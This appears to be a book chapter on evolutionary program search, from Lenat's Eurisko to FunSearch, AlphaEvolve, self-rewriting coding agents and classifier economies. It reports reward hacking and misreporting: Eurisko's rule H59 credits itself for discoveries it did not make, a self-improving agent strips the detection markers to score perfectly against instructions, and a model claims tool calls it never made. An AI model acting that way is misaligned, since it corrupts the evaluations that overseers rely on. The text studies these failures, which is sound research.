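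Rewriting heuristics worked much less well from the start. Each had an "if" part and a "then" part, and many of these parts were more than a page of Lisp. A small change to a page of code usually breaks it, as Friedberg had found with his randomly altered programs.

To fix this, Lenat changed how the heuristics were represented. He looked for things that many heuristics did and gave each its own labelled *slot*. Many printed a message just before they finished, for example, so he created a slot for final messages and moved that code into it. Eventually dozens of specialised slots replaced the original "if" and "then" parts, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each slot had a known purpose and format, which made it easier to change its contents without breaking them.

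According to Lenat, the old methods of combining and altering code then began to produce a high percentage of good heuristics. Eurisko also learned to propose new slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat developed the slots gradually over six years while changing other parts of the program, and he doesn't report what percentage of heuristics were good before and after. His explanation is plausible, and it fits Altenberg's later argument that representation and variation operators must match.

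The results in mathematics were modest. Eurisko began with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in 500 hours of computing. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once, which Eurisko derived from the slowness of finding all the factors of a number. Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored those fields too thoroughly, or that he had represented the mathematics in too traditional a way.

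Eurisko did better at designing three-dimensional microchips, a field with no experts to copy. Lenat and colleagues first had it search systematically through arrangements of small blocks of material. This produced few useful designs, though a week-long run found a very compact memory circuit. When they added heuristics, one that favoured symmetry almost immediately led to a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. James Gibbons, an electronics researcher at Stanford, successfully built it in April 1982. Even with heuristics, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

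### A fleet of 96 small ships

Eurisko became famous for winning a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, part of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled well over a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with about ten possible values each, which allows some 10^50 designs for a single ship. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships of different designs. The battles required little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won.

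Lenat entered the rules and the game's concepts by hand as 146 *units*, Eurisko's name for its frames. He also supplied a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then improved it by trial and error:

1. It altered the fleet, at first at random, and discarded illegal designs.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner.
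4. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets to test them separately.
5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

Eurisko soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all improved the fleet. It also found a broader rule, that the best value for almost any feature was nearly but not quite the most extreme one allowed. The final fleet had 96 ships, of which about 75 were of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small weapons.

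Most of the other players brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. The count was 70 against 11 after the second exchange and 46 against 1 after two more. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

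Lenat won the final with an unusual ship. In a simulated battle, a small lifeboat had survived because it was too agile for any enemy weapon to hit. If his main fleet began to lose, Lenat could leave a ship like this alone at the front, withdraw the others for repairs and then restart the battle. He explained this to his last opponent, who surrendered.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, partly by banning the repair of ships during a battle. Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or useless, but its rule about nearly extreme values still helped. Eurisko designed a new fleet, mostly of fast ships with no armour, and won again. This is the best evidence that it had learned something more general than a single winning design.

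### Who won, and at what?

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results every morning, removing heuristics he thought were wrong or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. The project used 1,300 hours of computing, mostly overnight. He estimated that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. His morning reviews resemble the experimenter's role in Turing's plan for the child machine.

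The 60/40 split is only Lenat's impression, and he does not report a run without his intervention. It is also unclear how much credit Eurisko deserves for the lifeboat. His 1983 paper describes how it became a rule of fleet design, but the 1982 article on microchips states that Eurisko did not fully appreciate the ship's importance and that Lenat made sure to include one. He also does not report testing a simple hill climber with the same simulator and 1,300 hours. He reasonably thought that neither systematic search nor random sampling was likely to succeed in so large a space, but hill climbing is a different method. Without that comparison, the victories do not show how much the heuristics contributed.

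Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited gaps in the rules. When an enemy hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to a real navy. He called the discoveries loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen, and pointed out that his goal was to win the tournament. Eurisko succeeded by that measure. Lenat thought its lack of common sense had helped, because other players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, while Eurisko had few expectations about what makes a good fleet. But a program that learns only from a simulator can't correct the simulator's mistakes. Lenat remarked that a program experimenting in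 a Newtonian simulation might rediscover Newton's laws but would never discover Einstein's.

### The heuristic that took the credit

Eurisko scored its own heuristics partly by what they produced. Each concept had a record of who or what had created it, and a heuristic that helped to create valuable things gained worth, on a scale that went up to 1,000.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not at first see why it was so useful. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing.

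Most of the creatures and programs in the previous section exploited errors in a measure they could not change, but the rule H59 altered the records that determined its own score. It did not need a goal of its own to do this, because Eurisko assigned credit in a way that rewarded any rule with this effect.

This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had access to all its code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat put there. He finally added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Such a layer can stop a heuristic from tampering with the records, but it cannot make the score a better measure of what the designer wants. It would not have stopped Eurisko from exploiting the loopholes in Traveller, which required no tampering.

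Eurisko wrote another heuristic in what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". The rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That included the rule itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which solved the problem. If Eurisko had deleted it last, it would have lost every heuristic it had written.

Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also rewrite the code that controlled it. He stored its main cycle of choosing a task, carrying it out and reviewing the result in a form that Eurisko could change, but its changes always introduced bugs. It did little better with ordinary Lisp code. It learned that one equality test was faster than another and tried swapping them throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most of the swaps to the faster test caused bugs, because that test sometimes gives the wrong answer. At one point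 Eurisko worked out how to overwrite some of Lisp's basic data and began to destroy the system it was running on.

Eurisko's self-modification worked only where Lenat had divided the material into small labelled pieces. He described large programs as having thousands of parts "in a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is likely to cause an error. Eurisko could improve some of its heuristics, but it did not keep getting better at improving itself. Lenat then turned to Cyc.

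### Could anyone check the results?

AM impressed many people, but few could examine it. Wolfram remembers asking Lenat what he had put into the program and what he had got out of it, and coming away unconvinced. The question is fair for any discovery program, because a designer who knows the answers can easily build in the steps that lead to them. Lenat had tried to avoid this by leaving out heuristics that would help in only one situation.

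Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in *AM* that much AI research consisted of large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, which gave later researchers no stable base to build on. They used the AM program as an example, finding its performance impressive but its techniques somewhat obscure. For example, some of its rules applied only if other rules had already failed, and the thesis did not make clear how AM could detect this.

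Lenat accepted much of the criticism. He explained that AM ran each group of rules twice and kept a record of what had happened, so a rule could depend on the results of the others. He also conceded that he had written several of the rules listed in the thesis as single large pieces of code, so the program had about 150 rules, some very big. But he maintained that he had described the control system accurately and had only left out detail about some of the rules.

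Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* appeared directly after the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It presents the argument about Lisp and mathematics, and discusses where the meaning of a machine's discoveries lies. The reply was generous to the critics because it credited much of AM's success to the representation instead of the program's reasoning, but it did not give anyone else a way to repeat the results.

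Kenneth Haase, a researcher at MIT, came closest to doing so. He talked with Lenat, spent some hours using Eurisko and wrote his own version, called Cyrano. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) reports that an early version reproduced about half of AM's reported results. This is good evidence that the method worked to some extent, though Haase had followed Lenat's design closely.

Haase thought that the argument about Lisp was correct but incomplete. The definition of multiplication was only one editing step from AM's starting point, and that of divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. AM added a series of new concepts that directed its search, leading it to define numbers and then identify primes as worth studying.

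A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), examines how AM reached numbers. AM had already generalised equality into the idea of two lists having the same size. A procedure called CANONIZE then searched for a way to make any two lists of the same size identical. The solution was to replace every item with the symbol T, so (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). That list can stand for the number 3, and Lenat named the new concept "Numbers".

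AM used CANONIZE only once, although all its work on number theory depended on the result. The procedure could recognise only a few simple ways of changing a list, such as reordering its items or replacing them. A row of identical Ts had no further structure for it to work on. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if the methods that create its concepts can also work on those concepts. This helps explain why AM stalled, and is a separate reason from the growing length of its definitions.

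Haase also praised Lenat for investigating AM's failures, which he thought was unusual in AI. But Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it had succeeded and failed. Lenat's experiments with AM's settings were a start, but only he had run them.

The original programs seemed lost for decades, and Lenat said he had not kept copies. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found the code for AM and Eurisko in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another user later ran Eurisko on a modern version of Lenat's Lisp system "with almost no changes".

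The discovery shows that Eurisko was a working program and lets anyone compare its code with the published descriptions. It does not show that Eurisko would design the winning fleets again or produce useful heuristics without Lenat's supervision. Eurisko's units recorded who or what had created them and when, so surviving files may show which heuristics the program wrote for itself. They are much less likely to show which ones Lenat deleted each morning, and without that record nobody can calculate what share of Eurisko's heuristics were useful.

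## How much does it help to make variation informed?

Lenat's small labelled slots raised Eurisko's hit rate. The value of a higher hit rate depends on the cost of each attempt. If a candidate costs g to make and t to test, and a fraction h of candidates are useful, a search spends on average

(g + t) / h

for each useful one. The table shows how long one computer would need to find a single useful candidate if making candidates took no time.

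| Time per test | Hit rate of 1 in a million | Hit rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 100 seconds |
| 1 minute | 2 years | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 4 days |

A design usually needs many improvements, one after another. If each test takes a second, fifteen improvements would take almost six months at the lower hit rate and 25 minutes at the higher one. If each test takes an hour, only the higher hit rate is practical.

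Informed candidates usually cost more to make. A random mutation is almost free, but each reply from a language model costs money. If the model's hit rate is 10,000 times higher, using the model saves money only if each attempt costs less than 10,000 times as much as a random one. For example, if a random candidate costs a thousandth of a cent to make and test, an informed one must cost less than ten cents to save money.

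Lenat thought that programs like Eurisko suited a middle range of hit rates, such as Eurisko's one in 500 for microchips. At one in a billion, the task would have been out of reach in the 1980s, and at one in five nobody would have needed an AI program.

### Lenat's simulated animals

Lenat also used Eurisko to guide a simulation of evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. Eurisko looked for traits that had changed together in improved animals, and made future mutations of one more likely to alter the other. One such rule linked a weaker defence in combat to a keener sense of nearby predators.

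With these rules, a single offspring could have thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat reports that evolution made almost no progress when mutation was random and rapid progress when the rules guided it.

Linked mutations help most when several changes are useful only together. Suppose each of four changes has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and an animal benefits only if it has all four. Random mutation produces such an animal once in 100 million births. If a rule gives each of the other three changes a 50 per cent chance whenever the first occurs, such an animal appears once in 800 births. But Eurisko could learn the rule only from animals that had already improved, so some smaller combination of changes had to be useful first.

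Lenat's 1983 paper describes the experiment in two paragraphs and gives no figures, not even the number of traits, animals, generations or runs, so readers cannot work out how much the rules raised the hit rate. Lenat suggested that real DNA might contain rules of this kind, but he called the idea radical and did not know whether it was biologically valid. He noted that human DNA seems to lack a rule linking larger skulls to wider birth canals.

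### FunSearch

Eurisko had to learn its rules separately for each subject. A language model trained on large amounts of human-written code can suggest sensible changes to almost any program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used such a model in place of the hand-designed mutations of genetic programming.

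One of its tasks was the cap set problem. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 strings of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Each string is a point, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. FunSearch worked as follows:

1. **Specification.** The researchers wrote an evaluator and the skeleton of a program. The skeleton takes the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the short function that sets the priorities.
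2. **Prompt.** FunSearch draws two earlier functions from its store, favouring short ones with high scores. The prompt shows the worse function, then the better one, then the name of a third function with nothing in it.
3. **Candidate.** The language model writes the third function.
4. **Evaluator.** A computer runs the completed program. It discards the function if the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, the score is the number of points in the set.
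5. **Program store.** The new function joins the store, which consists of separate populations called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from one of the others.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. But only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, and the paper's results took about a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one. They regarded it mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with "occasionally interesting ideas", and relied on the evaluator to find the good ones.

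People also improved the search while it was under way. In a related problem, FunSearch was used to raise the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions. It first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the evolved program, noticed a symmetry in its solution and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four fifths of the total gain came after people had narrowed the search space.

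### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system used the same loop with much stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 20 lines | A whole file, with up to hundreds of lines evolving |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
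| Benefit from a larger model | None | Better results |

AlphaEvolve's prompts contain several earlier programs with their scores, and can include equations or research papers. Two Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, return edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. The evaluator can start with easy tests, so that weak programs fail before they use much computing time. AlphaEvolve stores programs that differ from one another as well as those with the highest scores. Because it needs only thousands of candidates, its users can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one.

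AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, the new method uses about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's for matrices with 1,024 rows. AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, which took 15 successive mutations.

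Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also sped up an operation used to train Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had slightly sped up the training of its own underlying model, though people chose the task and wrote the test.

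*CodeEvolve* (2025), which appeared five months after AlphaEvolve, presents a system that anyone can inspect and that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine mathematical problems.

To test what evolution contributed, Novikov and colleagues compared the full system with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier improvements. They ran both on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The full system did significantly better on both problems. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when the researchers used only a small model or left the problem's background out of the prompt. Both the model and the evolution therefore mattered in these tests. But two tasks are a small sample, and the comparison does not show whether a much simpler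 way of building on earlier programs would have been enough.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs for a separate task. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would instead rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

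Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and ordinary code that directs it. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system selects an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent's model examines the record of the agent's test results and proposes a new feature, which the agent then adds to its own code. The resulting offspring joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

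Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran three restricted versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved on part of each benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
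| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

In the fourth row's version, a fixed agent proposed all the changes, so comparing it with the full system shows the effect of self-improvement. That version gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench and the full system gained 30, so self-improvement added 11 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from a fixed agent proposing changes and an archive keeping them. The archive mattered a great deal, because a single bad change could cripple the version that always built on its latest agent.

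Self-improvement also seems to have made new agents more likely to work. In the full system, 51 per cent of them could still edit code, against 33 per cent when the original agent made every change. Both versions did far better than Eurisko, whose attempts to rewrite its main control code always caused bugs.

The scores of the best agents are probably too high, because choosing the best of many agents on a few tasks favours lucky ones. The Polyglot score of 38.0 per cent came from 50 tasks, and the same agent solved 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each restricted version.

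The new features included replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, making several attempts at a task, and using a model to pick the best attempt. Some gains carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Polyglot, but the evidence there is weak, because the agent evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point with either Claude model.

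The agent that gamed its score by removing markers, mentioned earlier, came from a separate experiment. The agents' model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not. To detect this, the agents' code put special markers in the record of each real tool use. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. The agent that removed the markers reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, despite an instruction not to change them. The best agent that did not game its score reached 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

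A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and some parts of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not change their model, the archive or the rule for selecting parents. Later projects have altered some of these parts:

- **Huxley–Gödel Machine.** According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, it guides the search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is a response to the credit assignment problem, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent offspring.
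- **Live-SWE-Agent.** The same survey describes an agent that changes its own tools while it is working on a task, without a separate period of evolution.
- **Hyperagents.** *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this system as one that can also edit its procedure for making modifications, with gains in more than one field.
- **Group-Evolving Agents.** *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes that agents share their experience as they improve.

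### Would simple resampling do as well?

These results may show that evolutionary search works well once it has good mutations to work with. But the language model might account for nearly all of the success, in which case asking it the same question many times would do almost as well. The best way to decide is to compare the two methods using the same model and the same amount of compute.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this with two simple methods. *Independent sampling* generates many programs with the model and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and generates another batch. It favours high-scoring programs only when it picks the final winner. The table shows how often each method matched or beat a more elaborate evolutionary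 system.

| Tasks | Budget for each task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Elaborate selection evidently added little on most of these tasks, but seeing earlier programs did help in the machine-learning competitions, where independent sampling did badly. The mathematical comparison has some weaknesses, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem and could not test AlphaEvolve itself, which is not public. They think the result also holds for larger budgets, and cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and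 found that a very simple system could compete with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems.

The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions is the main exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap cannot be attributed to evolution alone. But this was one of the two problems on which AlphaEvolve did significantly better with evolution than without it. Gideoni and colleagues point out that models tend to start by writing out a solution to this problem directly instead of extending a known one, so methods that build on earlier attempts should have an advantage.

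How much informed variation helps depends on the problem. Suppose a good program needs k improvements, and the model has a chance p of making the next one when it sees the program so far. Evolution then needs about k/p attempts. A method that always starts from the original program has to make all k improvements in a single attempt, so it needs about 1/p^k attempts.

| Chance of each improvement | Improvements needed | Attempts with evolution | Attempts from the original program |
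|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 300 | 1 million |
| 1 in 2 | 15 | 30 | 33,000 |

The calculation assumes the improvements are independent and each one raises the score. If so, resampling is almost as good as evolution when the model is strong and the task is short, but hopeless when the task needs many steps. A better model therefore makes evolution less necessary on any given problem, but also makes longer problems worth attempting.

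Evolution and independent sampling both improve with more attempts, so a rising score is not evidence for evolution. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that increasing the number of model calls from 45 to 200 raised an evolved controller's success rate from 40 to 70 per cent, but more independent samples might have helped too. The model calls in that project cost far more than the tests, whereas with random mutation the tests usually cost more than generating the variants.

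Repeated sampling can also waste money on near-copies. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that separate calls with similar prompts often return almost the same program, since no call includes what the others produced. It therefore asks the model for several different programs in one reply. A varied program store can also reduce near-copies by changing the examples in the prompt.

Some developers are giving the model more of the work. The University of Virginia's *Module*, a set of course notes on coding agents, describes AVO, a system that NVIDIA introduced in March 2026. In AlphaEvolve, the model proposes an edit without being able to test it first. AVO replaces that single reply with a coding agent that can run its edit, read measurements, consult documentation and correct mistakes before it submits a candidate, so much of the trial and error happens within a single mutation. Each candidate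 takes more computation, but a larger share should succeed.

The evidence suggests that most of the advantage over older evolutionary methods comes from the model, though evolution adds a lot on problems that need long chains of improvements. The model's knowledge comes from human code, so these systems also rely on human knowledge, which Sutton's bitter lesson warns against. Both evolution and resampling need an automatic test to pick out the few good programs among thousands.

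How people set up the problem can matter more than either method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing problem with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and it found its best published result every time. With a plainer prompt, it did so in only one of three runs. On another problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni's team tested reached the same figure. When the team rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of solutions, all three reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

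*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, likewise found that a good formulation could determine whether the system made progress or got stuck. Finding one can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

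## What did projects that joined cognition with evolution learn?

AlphaEvolve and most other evolutionary programs score each candidate as a whole. That is enough for a short program with one task, but a mind would have many parts working together, and evolving better parts requires knowing which ones help. From the late 1970s to the 2000s, several projects combined a theory of cognition with ideas from evolution, and this problem, called credit assignment, shaped all of them.

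### Holland's classifier systems

In 1978 John Holland and the psychologist Judith Reitman published Cognitive System Level One, or CS-1, which learned to run simple mazes. Like Soar, it stored knowledge as if-then rules, but a genetic algorithm bred new rules from the successful ones. Holland called the rules *classifiers*. Each has a condition such as 1#0, where # matches 0 or 1. When the condition matches, the rule can post a message, which may match the conditions of other rules.

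Every rule also has a *strength*, a number that affects both how often it acts and how often it breeds. CS-1 waited for a reward and then adjusted all the rules that had acted since the last one. Holland later developed the *bucket brigade*, which needs no record of the past. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes it as a small economy:

1. Every rule whose condition matches makes a bid, which is a small fraction of its strength. Rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction.
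2. The highest bidders act, and each loses the amount of its bid.
3. Each bid goes to the rules whose messages triggered the bidder, in equal shares.
4. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

Suppose that rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. In the first run, A passes 10 to the environment, B passes 10 to A, and C passes 10 to B. With the reward, C ends at 140, while A and B are back at 100. In the second run C bids 14, so B gains 4. A gains nothing until the third run, when B bids 10.4.

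| Rule | Start | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 | Runs needed to reach 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.4 | 27 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 104 | 111.2 | 17 |
| C | 100 | 140 | 176 | 208.4 | 7 |

All three strengths eventually approach 500, where each rule gains as much strength as it gives up. But each rule added to the chain delays the first rule's rise by about ten runs. In a chain of a hundred, the first rule would need about a thousand runs to reach 300, and before then other rules may outbid it or the genetic algorithm may replace it.

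Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a long activity, such as "going home". Because this rule is still active when the reward arrives, it gains strength at once. The next time the rule that starts the activity acts, the general rule passes some of that strength to it. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) proposed scoring whole sets of rules as well as single rules. Even so, *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that classifier systems rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

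Freeloading was the other problem. Suppose rule B does the work that rule C depends on. Holland considered a freeloader that posts the message C is waiting for without doing that work. C also checks the environment, so it usually fails to act, and the freeloader pays its bid and gets nothing back. But this holds only if the freeloader acts alone. If it is active at the same time as B, it gets half of C's bid.

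A rule can also gain strength by sharing a reward it did not help produce. Suppose that a useless rule D, which responds directly to the environment, is always active when C earns the reward. C and D then get 25 each. If D also bids a tenth of its strength, both rules settle at 250, so their strengths no longer show which one is useful. A and B also settle at 250 instead of 500. Holland's "going home" rule gains its strength in the same way as D, by being active at the right moment, so the equal split that makes his remedy work also strengthens useless rules.

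In later experiments, rules with overly general conditions could make a whole system break down as chains of rules got longer. Such a rule may receive a large reward in one situation and act wrongly in another. In 1995 Stewart Wilson proposed breeding from the rules that best predicted their own reward instead of those that received the most, and most research on classifier systems moved in that direction.

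### Hayek and the right to act

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought Holland's economy failed because it lacked property rights. He named his own system Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some of its principles came from *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), which compared ecosystems, markets and Eurisko as ways to evolve competent programs.

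Hayek consists of small programs called agents, each with a sum of money. At any time one agent owns the whole world, meaning the problem in its current state, and only the owner may act on it. Ownership changes through a series of auctions:

1. Each agent simulates what its program would do to the world and estimates the value of the result. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and becomes the new owner.
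3. The new owner acts, keeps any reward, and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

In Hayek, an agent with enough money creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it some starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Hayek deletes agents whose money falls below their starting capital. It also charges a tiny tax on every instruction, which favours efficient programs.

Trades between agents don't change the total amount of money, because whatever one agent pays, another receives. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the whole system gets from the world.

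To see why, suppose an agent can finish a problem and bids 48 for the world. An idle agent can buy the world only by bidding more, say 49. Because the idle agent changes nothing, the next agent still bids 48, and the idle agent loses 1. An agent that makes the problem harder loses even more. The table shows how Hayek deals with several ways of earning money without helping.

| Strategy | Why it can pay elsewhere | What blocks it in Hayek |
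|---|---|---|
| Being active when the reward arrives | All active rules share the reward | Only the owner gets the reward, and ownership costs a winning bid |
| Triggering a useful rule without preparing the world for it | The useful rule pays everyone who triggered it | Buyers pay only the owner, and bid for the state of the world |
| Claiming credit for others' work, as Eurisko's rule H59 did | The program trusts its list of contributors | Credit comes from sales, and agents cannot alter the accounts |
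| Collecting money that the system creates | The total can grow without any reward | Every payment comes out of another agent's money |

### Stacking blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is the target, and the other three together contain the same colours in a random arrangement. The program must copy the target by moving one top block at a time, then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward only for a perfect copy. Training started with a single block, and the problems grew as Hayek learned to solve them, much as Minsky had recommended.

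Some versions had a built-in instruction that counted how many blocks were already correct, starting from the bottom. The table gives the height of the target stacks each method could solve.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Hayek with the counting instruction | Almost 90% of 200-block targets in the best run |
| Hayek without it | About 50 blocks |
| Neural network with temporal-difference learning, given the count | 8 blocks |
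| The same method without the count | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block targets |
| Hill climbing on programs | About 4 blocks |

*Temporal-difference learning* trains a program to estimate how good each position is by comparing its successive estimates. The version in the table had an easier task because it did not have to detect when it had finished. But Baum and Durdanovic ran these rival methods themselves, and their neural network received only the top five blocks of each stack as input, so a specialist in those methods might have got better results. Crossover helped genetic programming greatly on this puzzle, unlike in Angeline's tests, but genetic programming still solved only the smallest problems.

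Better evidence that ownership matters comes from changing only one of Hayek's rules. Wilson had suggested choosing the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win. When Hayek did this, an owner could lose the world to a low bidder, and the system never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting instruction. When programming errors let agents create money, they quickly learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into nearly random agents.

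The successful version evolved three types of agent. A few agents cleared wrong blocks off the copy. About a thousand others added blocks in different ways. Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the agent that made the most progress usually won. A third type declared the puzzle finished. Hundreds of agents could act in turn before any reward arrived, a far longer chain than classifier systems had produced.

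Without the counting instruction, Hayek evolved only an approximate count, because the exact formula was too large a jump from the approximate one. Baum and Durdanovic then added an instruction that runs one of two pieces of code at random. An agent containing both an old formula and a new one earns an amount between what each would earn alone, and a later mutation can make the better one permanent. With this instruction, Hayek consistently found the exact formula, but the evolved formula was slow to run, so Hayek had reached only 20 blocks after a week.

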